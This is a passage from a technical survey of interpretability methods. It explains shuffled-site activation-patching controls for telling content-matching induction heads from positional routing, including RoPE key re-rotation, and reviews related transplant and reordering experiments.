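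The aligned patch is a good baseline because it overwrites the same sites with the same vectors as the shuffled patch. Looser comparisons can mislead. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) first reported a large advantage for its method of choosing which layers to ablate, but that method ablated 2.57 layers on average while the control ablated one. The large advantage disappeared once the control matched the method in the number and depth of layers.

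### Shuffling tokens, labels or donors

Several published controls have similar names but test other things. Some shuffle tokens, which makes the model compute new states for the new order. To find components that detect duplicates, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) follows a random sequence with a randomly reordered copy, so every token recurs but the order doesn't. In the running example, reordering the text would let the previous-token head write new tags, which the shuffled-site control has to prevent.

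Other controls shuffle labels, as Zou and colleagues did to check whether redirected attention selects a slot or a memorised label. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for components of a vision-language model that affect how it judges hazards, permutes the class labels of its examples 20 times and repeats the whole selection process each time. This shows what the process finds when the labels carry no information.

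A third group shuffles donors. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) applies the change meant for one prompt to another of similar length, using a derangement so that no prompt is its own donor. The "shuffled-token donor" in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) is a prompt with the same rule and the same number of examples but different random tokens. An effect that persists with this donor can't depend on the particular tokens. Both studies still apply the patch in its usual place.

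The method most similar to a shuffled-site control comes from work on video. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffles the frames of a video and then gives each frame the internal states it had in the original order. This writes states saved at one slot into another, while each slot keeps its own RoPE position. The operation is nearly the same, but its purpose is to find which layers can restore the model's original behaviour.

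### A constructed example

This example is derived from the hypotheses, not measured. The target prompt is BOS A B C D E A, and the donor is BOS A X C D E A. The model has two layers. The first tags each state with the previous token, and the second contains the induction head. For now, suppose the model applies position at the slot, as RoPE does.

The experimenter saves the donor's states after the first layer at positions 2 through 5. The shuffled patch moves the state from position 2 to position 4, 3 to 5, 4 to 3, and 5 to 2.

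| Slot | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned patch | X, after A | C, after X | D, after C | E, after D |
| Shuffled patch | E, after D | D, after C | X, after A | C, after X |

Positions 0, 1 and 6 keep the target's own states. Position 0 holds BOS, the first token, which many heads attend to heavily, so moving its state would disturb them in ways unrelated to induction. Position 1 holds the earlier A, so moving its state would change what a positional pointer refers to. Position 6 supplies the query.

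Under the aligned patch, both hypotheses predict that the model outputs X. Under the shuffled patch, a head that matches content finds "after A" at slot 4 and copies X, while a head fixed on slot 2 copies E. If the model still predicts B, some of the target's original information has survived the patch.

A positional pointer also predicts E here. The earlier head has already passed on the position of the first A, which hasn't moved, so the induction head still attends to slot 2. The control therefore distinguishes content matching from every kind of positional routing, but not a pointer from a fixed slot.

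### Moving keys and values separately

An induction head matches on the tag but copies the token, so an experimenter can move only its keys or only its values and predict a different result for each.

Suppose every key and value at positions 2 to 5 comes from the donor, and let $\pi_K$ and $\pi_V$ be the permutations applied to the keys and the values. The key that matches A started at position 2 and is now at slot $\pi_K(2)$. The content matcher copies whichever value is now at that slot, so its answer is the donor token from position

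$$\pi_V^{-1}(\pi_K(2))$$

The fixed-slot head always reads slot 2, so its answer is the donor token from position $\pi_V^{-1}(2)$. These two expressions give every cell in the first two columns below. The last column covers the case where a programming error leaves everything in place.

| What moves | Content matching | Fixed slot 2 | Shuffle fails silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole states | X | E | X |
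| Keys only | D | X | X |
| Values only | E | E | X |

When whole states move, the two permutations are the same, so they cancel out for the content matcher. This gives position 2 and the answer X. The fixed-slot head gets the value from position 5, which is E.

When only the keys move, the matching key goes to slot 4, but the value there is still D. The content matcher attends to slot 4 and copies D. The fixed-slot head still copies X from slot 2.

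When only values move, the matching key is still at slot 2, so both heads attend there. Both copy E, because slot 2 now has the value from position 5.

Only the first two shuffles can distinguish the hypotheses. The values-only shuffle checks the intervention. If the answer doesn't change to E, either X is reaching the output by another route or the patch hasn't worked.

The last column shows why all three should be run. If an error leaves everything in place, the whole-state result looks like content matching and the keys-only result looks like a fixed slot, so either shuffle alone could support a false conclusion. Running all three reveals the error because the sequence X, X, X fits neither hypothesis.

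The choice of permutation also matters. Swapping positions 2 and 4 would make D both the fixed-slot answer when whole states move and the content-matching answer when only keys move. The four-step cycle in the example gives those two outcomes different letters, so mistakes are easier to notice.

In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a keys-only shuffle would redirect all of those heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids this problem by patching head outputs, and it notes that the TransformerLens software library makes a separate copy of the key and value weights for each head. With these copies, an experimenter can change one head's keys without affecting the others.

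### Why a falling score is weak evidence

If the shuffled patch lowers the probability of X, the drop alone doesn't show why, as with edits to the text. The head may have kept attending to slot 2 and copied E, it may have attended to X in slot 4 but failed to copy it properly, or the rest of the model may have stopped working normally.

Patching can do damage because it combines activations that never occur together in ordinary use. The layers after the patch then compute new activations from a mixture of the donor and target runs. *Input swap graphs* calls these "chimera" activations, which appear in neither original run.

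Experiments with noise show how damaged states can mislead. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 small normally helps detect repeated names. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* corrupted the second name with random noise, patching made this head appear to hurt performance. Replacing the name with another name didn't produce that result. The noise had largely removed the head's usual attention to the first name, so the experiment was measuring a head that no longer did its normal job.

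Shuffled states are less artificial than noise because the model produced every one of them, but their arrangement is still unnatural. In a left-to-right model, the state at a position can't depend on later tokens. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses this fact to prove that such models can't undo an arbitrary reordering of their input within the original positions. Any permutation that changes the order moves at least one item to an earlier position, where the model hasn't read it yet. For the same reason, every shuffled patch puts at least one state where the model could never have produced it. In the example, the state for E now sits at slot 2 and contains information about D, which the donor run first read at position 4.

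So the model's answer matters more than the size of the drop. A head fixed on slot 2 should consistently produce E, whereas damage alone shouldn't favor E. Wu and colleagues used the same reasoning when they chose prompts for which patching the pattern and patching the output would give different answers.

The rate of E answers still needs a baseline, because a damaged model might pick one of the letters C, D, E and X at random and so answer E a quarter of the time. The experimenter should compare the rate of E with the rates of C and D, which neither hypothesis predicts when whole states move. The experimenter can also change the permutation. If slot 2 receives C instead of E, the fixed-slot prediction changes to C. If the model's answer also changes to C, damage is a very unlikely explanation.

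### How a ratio of effects can mislead

It is tempting to summarise the result as the fraction of the aligned patch's effect that survives shuffling. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the logit of X minus the logit of B, and let the subscript 0 mark the unpatched target run. The ratio is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathrm{LD}_0}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{aligned}} - \mathrm{LD}_0}$$

This resembles the normalised effect that patching studies usually report, with the aligned patch as the reference. A value of 1 seems to mean that shuffling made no difference, but a value of 0 does not mean that it removed the effect completely. The illustrative logits below show why.

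| Run | B | X | D | E | X minus B | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched target | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Aligned patch | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Shuffled, head follows content | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Shuffled, head stays on slot 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled, head produces nothing useful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

A perfect fixed-slot head and a head that the shuffle has disabled both score 0.5. Any patch at these positions removes B, which accounts for half the apparent effect. The head's routing doesn't depend on content in either case, but someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that half of it does.

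A better measure compares the two predicted answers within the shuffled run. The logit of X minus the logit of E is 6 for the content matcher, −6 for the fixed-slot head and 0 for the disabled head. Reporting how often each letter ranks first also shows whether an intermediate average comes from mixing two kinds of prompt.

Ratios also become unstable when the aligned patch has little effect. Suppose the aligned effects on two prompts are 10 and 0.1, and the shuffled effects are 1 and 0.3. The individual ratios are 0.1 and 3, so their average is 1.55, which suggests that shuffling strengthens the effect. The second prompt dominates this average even though it contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. Dividing the total shuffled effect by the total aligned effect instead gives 0.13.

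A ratio above 1 can also reveal a faulty patch. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched states from runs with a correct answer into runs with an incorrect one, layer by layer. In StableLM-2 1.6B, patching even the first layer appeared to restore the correct answer fully, and recovery on control prompts averaged 1.38. The first layer can't contain the results of later computations. Because of an indexing error, the saved states already held nearly final information. A patch can occasionally raise an answer beyond its level in the donor run, so the paper's claim that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1 is too strong. But the same excess at every layer was a clear sign of an error.

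### When position travels with the state

The predictions so far assume that position information stays with the slot when activations are shuffled. With absolute embeddings, position information is part of the activation and moves with it, so shuffling no longer separates position from content.

The problem follows from a general property of attention. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves that if an encoder's inputs change order, its outputs change order in the same way and are otherwise identical. The theorem concerns encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and the inputs include whatever position information the model uses. It doesn't hold for a whole left-to-right model, but a similar argument works for a single head at position 6, which can attend to all the moved positions. If its scores depend only on the query and the stored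 keys, then

$$\sum_{j} \frac{e^{q \cdot k_{\pi^{-1}(j)}}}{Z}\, v_{\pi^{-1}(j)} = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{q \cdot k_{j}}}{Z}\, v_{j}$$

where $\pi$ leaves unpatched positions alone and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials, which is the same on both sides. Both expressions add up the same terms in a different order. The head's output can't change, whatever rule it follows.

A fixed-slot head and a pointer therefore copy X when whole states move, just as a content matcher does. Moving only the keys gives D under every hypothesis. A purely positional head would therefore produce the sequence X, D, E too, even though that sequence would look like strong evidence for content matching in GPT-2.

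One possible remedy is to correct the address during the move. For the state that goes from position 2 to slot 4, the experimenter would write

$$\tilde{x}_4 = x_2^{\text{donor}} - p_2 + p_4$$

Subtracting $p_2$ wouldn't remove every trace of the original position in GPT-2, because early layers rebuild positional information in other forms, as the experiment with averaged embeddings showed. The corrected state would therefore contain information about two conflicting positions. If the corrected and uncorrected moves gave different results, that would suggest that the head uses the embedding. If they gave the same result, the head might still use one of the other positional signals.

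A cleaner solution is to run the control on a model that keeps position out of its states, such as the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied. When a state moves to a new slot in that model, its key automatically gets that slot's position embedding. The model also has only two layers, so the moved states can't affect any later heads.

RoPE models fall between these cases, because early layers can still write a position signal into the states. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* surveyed all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B and didn't find the group of early positional heads that it had found in GPT-2. That makes a pointer less likely in Gemma-2-2B, but one could still use a weaker or later signal. So in a RoPE model, the answer X is strong evidence against a fixed distance but weaker evidence against a pointer.

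### Re-rotating a cached key

If the model uses RoPE, the correct way to move keys directly also depends on whether the software saved them before or after the rotation.

If the patch moves whole states or unrotated keys, nothing more is needed, because the model rotates each key for the slot where it now sits. But the cache that models use to generate text usually stores rotated keys. A key saved at position $p$ is then $\hat{k}_p = R^p k$, where $R^p$ is the rotation for $p$ tokens. Within each RoPE pair, rotations add their angles, so turning by $p$ steps and then by $p' - p$ steps is the same as turning by $p'$ steps:

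$$R^{\,p'-p}\, \hat{k}_p = R^{\,p'-p} R^{p} k = R^{p'} k = \hat{k}_{p'}$$

Multiplying the cached key by $R^{p'-p}$ therefore gives it exactly the rotation it would have had at position $p'$. Values need no correction because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

Engineers use this identity to avoid reprocessing text a model has already seen. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) caches each example as if it began at position 0, then rotates its keys by $T_A$ steps when it follows an example $T_A$ tokens long. *KVBoost* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a key cached at position 50, which must be rotated by 1,000 steps before the model can use it at position 1,050.

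Without the correction, a query at position $i$ scores the moved key as

$$(R^i q)^{\top} \hat{k}_p = q^{\top} R^{\,p-i} k \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad q^{\top} R^{\,p'-i} k$$

The key keeps its old distance from the query even in its new slot. Suppose a head always attends four tokens back, all keys share a component, and one RoPE pair turns this component into a score of $6\cos(d-4)$ at distance $d$. The score is highest, at 6, when $d = 4$.

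| State now at | Distance from position 6 | Score with re-rotation | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 (E, from position 5) | 4 | 6.0 | −5.9 |
| Slot 4 (X, from position 2) | 2 | −2.5 | 6.0 |

With re-rotation, the head attends to slot 2 and copies E, as a positional head should. Without it, the head attends to slot 4 and copies X, so a purely positional head looks like a content matcher because its positional signal moved with the key. Absolute embeddings cause the same problem, and the same argument about reordered sums applies. The error always favours content matching, so it isn't random noise.

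For a head that matches content, leaving out the re-rotation may change little. Bento found that the strongest induction heads tend to be weakly coupled to RoPE, so rotating their keys should affect their scores only modestly. An individual head might still depend on distance. Running the shuffle with and without re-rotation tests this. If the answer is X both times, the change in rotation wasn't enough to redirect the head. If it is E with re-rotation and X without, the head was using distance.

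Re-rotation doesn't update the information that a state gathered from its old surroundings. Unnikrishnan's system has to deal with this as an error, because cached text reused after a different passage still reflects the passage that originally came before it, especially near the start of the reused text. The shuffled-site control depends on that leftover information. If X lost its "after A" tag when it moved to slot 4, a content matcher would have nothing to find.

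### Choosing the layer

The shuffle has to come after the previous-token step. If it came before the first layer of the example model, the previous-token head would effectively receive the tokens in the order BOS A E D X C A and would tag E with "after A". A content matcher and a fixed-slot head would then both attend to slot 2 and copy E, and the experiment would be no better than shuffling the text.

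In RoPE models, previous-token heads depend directly on the rotation applied at each slot. When Li removed the sine term from head 5.2 of Pythia-410m, the peak in the head's attention score at one token back flattened. Such a head will attend one slot back in the shuffled order, regardless of which state is there.

A deeper model may have previous-token heads in several layers. GPT-2 small has well-known ones in layers 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the experimenter shuffles the states after layer 2. The state for X at slot 4 already has the tag "after A", but A is now at slot 1 and E at slot 2, so the head in layer 4 adds "after A" to E as well. An induction head in layer 5 then has two matches and may copy E. That output would look like evidence for a fixed slot, even though the head matched content.

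Shuffling the states just before the induction head's layer avoids this, but heads in later layers can still read the moved states and write information from them into position 6. The final prediction then combines the effects of the head under study with those of everything that follows it. Moving only that head's keys and values leaves the states unchanged, but other induction heads can still copy X from its usual place. The clearest measurement is the head's own output, which the experimenter can convert directly into the head's contribution to each letter's logit.

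Later layers can also repair a disturbance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) turned one component of the residual stream by about 100 degrees at an early layer. In seven models, on one of the study's two prompt sets, the component had returned to within two degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. If a shuffle many layers before the induction head leaves the answer unchanged, the intervening layers may have altered the states before the head read them.

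Some architectures add the original information back after the patch. Qwen3-VL, one of the models in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, adds visual features to its states inside each of its first three layers. Patching only the input to the first layer lets shuffled features back in at the next two, so the study also patches all three.

### Checks that belong with the control

The first check is an identity patch, which saves a run's states and writes them back into the same run at the same positions. The logits should stay the same, apart from rounding. In every group of measurements, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes four such do-nothing interventions, one of which writes back cached states. An identity patch would probably have exposed the indexing error in StableLM-2. The check should compare all the logits,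 since a wrongly indexed state can leave the top answer unchanged.

An unrelated donor prompt tests whether the effect depends on a match. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of how language models handle words that a prompt has redefined, ran 50 controls per model with activations from a randomly chosen different item. For induction, the donor could be BOS Q Z C D E Q, with its activations patched in at their original positions. None of these activations has the tag "after A", so a head that matches content should have nothing to copy, while a head that always attends to slot 2 should copy Z.

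Comparing against random heads shows whether shuffling any head's keys would have the same effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* draws an equal number of heads from outside the circuit it identifies and patches them at the same positions. The random heads should also come from the same layers as the circuit's heads, because depth alone can change how much an intervention matters. As with attention knockouts, some of the random heads should attend strongly to the positions being tested.

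A shuffled-site control needs several permutations, so that the result is less likely to depend on one peculiar arrangement. Four states have nine derangements, and each of the other three slots receives the state for X in three of them. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which studies transformers that learn the rules of grid patterns from examples, zeroes attention at random positions as a control and averages over three random seeds. Where there are too few suitable positions, it leaves the query unchanged, which weakens the control because every unchanged query counts as a case with no effect. A shuffled-site experiment should instead exclude prompts with too few suitable positions from all its conditions.

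Several permutations can also reveal a positional preference too weak to change the answer. Suppose a match adds 6 to the attention score and slot 2 adds another 3. After the shuffle, X scores 6 at slot 4 and E scores 3 at slot 2. If the other five slots score 0, X gets 94 per cent of the attention, and the head looks like a pure content matcher. The preference is clearer in the scores before the softmax, where the matching state gets 9 at slot 2 and 6 elsewhere, and any other state gets 3 at slot 2 and 0 elsewhere. With enough permutations, an experimenter can estimate how much each state and each slot contributes to the score.

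The prompts need varied spacing as well. In the example, slot 2 is both a fixed index and four tokens before the final A, so a model that answers E could be using either the index or the distance. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) trains a small model on sequences with a repeated passage that is 24 to 48 tokens long and starts at a random position, so no single index or distance identifies the answer.

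In the shuffled-site control, adding one token before the pair separates index from distance. In BOS F A X C D E A, the source is at position 3, still four tokens before the final A. If the experimenter shuffles positions 3 to 6 in the same pattern as before, E moves to position 3 and X to position 5. A content matcher should still copy X, a head that looks four tokens back should copy E, and a head fixed on index 2 should now copy A.

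## Experiments that transplant or reorder internal states

Several published experiments move stored states between prompts or positions, but none appears to include a full shuffled-site control on a known induction head. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports from one such experiment that induction heads can keep copying normally while the token they copy changes. The other experiments mostly work with whole layers, sets of heads or entire caches, so their evidence about induction heads is indirect.

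### Asking one prompt's question in another prompt

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied tasks in which a prompt contains a context and a request, such as a short story followed by a question about which city it takes place in. They replaced the state at the final token of one prompt with the state at the final token of another, taken from the same layer. They left everything before the final token of the first prompt unchanged.

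Suppose the donor sequence is BOS A B C D E A and the target sequence is BOS D C F A E C. The donor's query is for the token that followed A, and the target's is for the token that followed C.

| Answer after the patch | What the patched state would have carried |
|---|---|
| F | Nothing that matters (the target answers its own request) |
| B | The donor's finished answer |
| E | The donor's request, which the model then answers from the target's context |
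| C | The position where the donor found its answer |

In the last case, an earlier head has already computed a pointer to position 1 in the donor, and the induction head in the target reads the next position. A head that always reads position 2 would also produce C, with or without the patch.

Patching the language model Pythia-2.8b at successively later layers produced every outcome except the positional one. Patches before layer 13 changed nothing. Around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question from the target's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. After layer 27, it mostly gave the donor's own answer. The request therefore reaches the final token some layers before the model retrieves the answer.

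Variengien and Winsor call the middle outcome request patching. They looked for it in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, testing each model only on tasks it could already do, and found it in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. A position computed in the donor would usually point to the wrong word in the target, so the patched state seems to describe what to look for rather than where it was in the donor. This fits content matching, but it also fits a pointer that forms later, because a head above the patched layer could use that description to find a position in the target and pass that position on.

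The evidence is weakest for induction itself. In most models, request patching peaked at earlier layers for induction tasks than for other tasks. But in large models the effect seemed absent for the more abstract induction task. Variengien and Winsor suggest this is because the models are wide and the task is simple. With many heads working in parallel, there may be no single layer at which the request is complete and retrieval hasn't begun.

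The experiment patched whole layers, so it doesn't identify the heads that did the retrieval. In a closer study of Pythia-2.8b, some heads attended to the city in a story and promoted it only if it was a particular city, such as Cusco. A standard induction head should copy whatever token it finds, so these heads don't look like induction heads.

### Copying the last number

The best evidence for routing by position comes from arithmetic. Language models solve more maths problems when they write out their working before the answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examined how small models get their final answer from this working. Each prompt contained a school maths problem, a worked solution and a marker after which the model had to give the answer.

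Liu moved the step containing the answer to different places in the solution and shuffled the other steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Place of the answer step | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| One quarter through | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Halfway | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Three quarters through | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| End | 99.2 | 96.3 |

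Accuracy rose sharply only when the answer step came last. Shuffling all the other steps then lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with the original order. So the logical order of the steps matters little to the models' accuracy, as long as the answer stays next to the marker.

Both models also copied wrong numbers from that place. When Liu added a sentence with a number that differed from the correct answer by one, the models gave that wrong number about 95 per cent of the time. When the added number was random, they gave it 87 to 88 per cent of the time.

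This looks like fixed-slot routing, but changing the words around the wrong number changed the result:

| Added text | Qwen copies the number | Llama copies the number |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

These models seem to select text that resembles a stated answer, with a bias towards the last instance, which combines the matching and positional terms described earlier. A head that read a fixed slot would copy the number regardless of the surrounding words. The numbers themselves can matter too. When the last number was an intermediate result from the same solution, Qwen copied it 86 per cent of the time but Llama only 25 per cent.

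The preference for the last number is also much weaker in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number 9.5 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 4.5 to 31.7 per cent of the time, depending on the number.

Liu also changed the positions that RoPE uses. Multiplying all the distances in an ordered solution by 2.5 caused no errors in 66 problems. A head that attended at an exact RoPE distance should have missed the answer, so this is evidence against a fixed-distance rule, though from a small sample. A second test in Qwen crossed the order of the steps with irregular position numbers, which skip ahead by between one and five at each token:

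| | Normal positions | Irregular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | 100% | 35.7% |
| Shuffled steps | 68.7% | 22.3% |

In Liu's table, irregular positions lowered accuracy by 64 points in ordered text and 46 in shuffled text. Shuffling lowered it by 31 points with regular positions and 13 with irregular ones. These results don't support Liu's conclusion that the order of the content matters more than position encoding. Liu points out that the irregular gaps are unlike anything in training, so much of the loss could be general damage. In that case the test can't be used to compare the two effects.

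### What the ordered heads restored

Liu then patched heads in Qwen to find out which ones the shuffle had disturbed. Each patch replaced only one head's output in the run with shuffled steps, using that head's output from the run with ordered steps. Liu chose the 20 heads that recovered most of the correct answer's logit on 34 problems and patched them together on 150 others. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 88.0 per cent, recovering 61 per cent of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

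The recovery shows that these heads' outputs contain information missing from the shuffled run, but it doesn't show how the heads obtained it. An output patch carries content as well as routing, so patching the output of any head that retrieved the answer in the ordered run supplies the number directly, whether the head attended to the last slot or matched the words "the answer is".

The patch might also restore information about order that other heads need. The most effective single head was in the first layer, and restoring it alone raised accuracy to 81.3 per cent. A first-layer head can't perform the standard induction step, so at least part of the improvement comes from something other than that step.

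Two further points weaken the link with induction heads. Liu does not report patching 20 random heads for comparison, although a random set would be unlikely to do as well because the recovery was concentrated in a small share of Qwen's 336 heads. Also, only two of the 20 patched heads were among Qwen's 20 strongest induction heads, and chance alone would give about 1.2. The overlap between induction heads and heads important for copying was larger in the other two models (five of 20 in Llama and seven of 20 in Gemma-2-2B), but Liu ran the patching experiment only in Qwen.

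One measure of attention suggests that most heads follow content more than position. When Liu shuffled the words of the solution, the attention of 95.8 per cent of Qwen's heads overlapped more with the same words in their new positions than with the same positions. Most heads in the network play no part in copying the answer, so this doesn't settle how the heads that do copy it behave.

Patching only the attention patterns would be more informative. A head that attends strictly by slot has the same pattern in both runs, so swapping them would change nothing. A head that attends to the answer sentence wherever it appears has a different pattern in each run, and patching in the ordered one would make it read whatever is at the end of the shuffled text. Until someone runs that test, the 61 per cent recovery is compatible with fixed-slot copying, content matching and the loss of order information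 in earlier layers.

### Restoring video frames

Models that answer questions about videos turn each frame into a group of tokens, so large blocks of states are easy to move. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* shuffles the frames of a video and then installs states saved from the run on the original video. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter versions of two models on several kinds of questions, including ones about the order and direction of events.

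| Condition | Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Shuffled frames | 54.5% | 56.8% |
| Shuffled, but each frame keeps its original RoPE position | 72.7% | 61.2% |
| Shuffled, with saved states at the first layer | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Shuffled, with saved states at the first three layers | not tested | 70.6% |

The method as written gives each frame its own saved state in its new slot, but the results suggest that the patch did something else. At the input to the first layer, the language model hasn't yet mixed information between frames, so the patch as described should change almost nothing, and Molmo2 should have stayed near 54.5 per cent. Instead, its score returned exactly to the original. The simplest explanation is that the patch put the states back into their original slots, which would make it an aligned patch rather than a shuffled one.

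The study uses a reversal test rather than patching to decide between position and content, because the saved states don't include RoPE. The test plays the frames backwards but keeps the RoPE positions running forwards. A model should describe the original event if it relies on RoPE and the reversed event if it relies on the sequence of frames. The test's four-option questions ask which way something is moving.

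| Model | Reversed answer, positions also reversed | Reversed answer, positions forward | Forward answer, positions forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

The last two columns use the same frames and differ only in which answer is counted. Each model consistently gave one of the two predicted answers, which confusion alone wouldn't produce. The first column, the control, shows that Molmo2 can recognise a reversed video when its positions agree with the frames.

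A difference in attention may explain part of the contrast between Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. In Qwen3-VL, a frame can attend only to frames that arrive before it, so its state can reflect the order of arrival even when RoPE indicates the opposite order. Molmo2 lets all the video tokens attend to one another, which removes that cue. The difference in attention doesn't explain the whole contrast, because PerceptionLM also restricts attention to earlier tokens, but its results fell between those of the other two models.

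The study didn't isolate any heads, but its measurements of stored states matter for designing a shuffled-site control. In Qwen3-VL 4B, a simple classifier could identify a frame's place in the order from its state 27 per cent of the time at the third layer and 84 per cent by the twentieth. With reversed RoPE positions this increase didn't happen, and installing clean states at the third layer didn't improve the answers. RoPE therefore seems to cause the middle layers to add positional information to the states.

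After a shuffle, classifiers trained on normal videos still identified the slot about 80 per cent of the time in Qwen3-VL, but the original frame no more than 2 per cent of the time. If text models behave the same way, a state moved from one slot to another in a middle layer would still encode its old position even after re-rotation, and the control would have the same problem as it does with absolute embeddings.

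### Moving cached keys while keeping their values

Work on long conversations tests the positions themselves more closely. To save memory, a system may keep only a small selection of the keys and values from a long text. The remaining keys normally keep their old RoPE positions, with large gaps between them. In *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, Hong and Zhang (2026) re-rotated the remaining keys to consecutive positions, placed the new question directly after them, and left the values unchanged.

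They varied the positions of the keys and the question separately in Qwen2-7B, using 500 questions about long conversations:

| Positions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Keys and question at their original positions | 26.4% |
| Keys moved together, question left where it was | 8.4% |
| Keys moved together, question placed after them | 36.2% |
| Question moved 2,048 positions later | 27.2% |
| Keys and question both moved 2,048 positions later | 27.2% |

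The last row checks the method. RoPE depends only on distance, so moving everything together should change nothing apart from rounding errors. The difference of 0.8 points, or four questions, therefore roughly shows how much the score can vary for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

Moving only the question had no larger effect than this. A head that had to find its source at an exact distance would have been off by 2,048 tokens, so these answers can't depend heavily on such heads. But distance still matters, because accuracy fell to less than a third of its original value when the keys moved together and the question stayed far away.

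Hong and Zhang also made the comparison here that comes closest to shuffling whole states. In Llama-3.1-8B, they gave the remaining states consecutive positions in random order. Each key moved with its value, and each state kept the information it had gathered in the original text, including any tag from a previous-token head. Over 200 questions, accuracy averaged 7.5 points higher across three random orders than with the original positions. Restoring the original order within the same compact range added another 7.0 points.

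The second comparison is the fair one for reordering because its random and ordered arrangements cover the same range of positions. Reordering did some harm, but the model could still find useful information after every state had received an arbitrary new position. Heads that relied on particular slots would have read unrelated states. The harm from random order may not come from routing, because some of the questions are about facts that changed during a conversation, and answering them requires knowing which statement came later.

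The experiment didn't identify induction heads, and another language model judged the complete answers. The results support content matching for retrieval in general, but individual heads could still behave differently.

Zhao and Mastorakis (2025), in *SemShareKV*, seem to have found the opposite. Their system reuses the cached keys and values from one prompt in another with similar meaning. It matches each token in the new prompt to a similar token in the old one and rearranges the cached states accordingly. They measured how far the rearranged cache was from the cache the model would have computed for the new prompt. Keys stored with their old rotations were closest, keys without rotation were further, and keys given new rotations after the rearrangement were furthest.

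That ranking is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of RoPE. A rotation doesn't change the distance between two vectors if it acts on both. Let $k$ be the key from the old prompt and $k'$ the correct key for the new prompt, both before rotation. At position $i$,

$$\lVert R^i k - R^i k' \rVert = \lVert k - k' \rVert$$

Applying the correct rotation after the rearrangement should therefore give the same distance as comparing the unrotated keys. If unrotated keys were instead compared with a correct cache that included rotations, adding the rotations should usually have reduced the distance. The reported increase suggests that the conditions differed in some other way, perhaps in the position numbers or the cache used for comparison.

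The old rotations may have done well because Zhao and Mastorakis included position when they matched the tokens, so many matches probably came from similar positions and already had nearly the right rotation. They also measured the distance between caches, not whether a head attended to the right token. Their result shows why an experimenter should verify the rotation before interpreting a shuffle, but it isn't evidence that re-rotation fails. Hong and Zhang checked their rotations against keys computed independently at the new positions.

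### When a transplant moves more than the claimed role

A transplanted state can change an answer in the expected direction without having the role the experimenter assigned to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke selected heads whose removal damaged particular tasks, such as arithmetic or date calculations, but they were not known to be induction heads.

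When Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted times, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats. The largest effect on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the normal activation of the most important head over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage, while restoring it only where the model wrote the answer repaired 6 per cent. By the usual standards, this head would be a good candidate for the component that selects the operation.

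Quirke then moved the head's state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the state represented "add", this should have made the addition answer more likely. The log-probability of that answer did rise, by 1.209.

As a control, Quirke repeated the transplant with a donor prompt that required the same operation as the target. The log-probability rose by 1.338, slightly more than before. The log-probabilities of other plausible answers also rose, including those of answers that only had the right format, so the head's state seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

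Across about eight combinations of model and task, Quirke found no head whose state cleanly transferred an operation. The method detected known task representations in prompts that left the task unspecified. But when a small model had learned to follow an explicit instruction to add or subtract, the method found a state that could override the instruction in only one of three training runs. A failure in the larger models could therefore mean that such a state exists somewhere the method didn't test.

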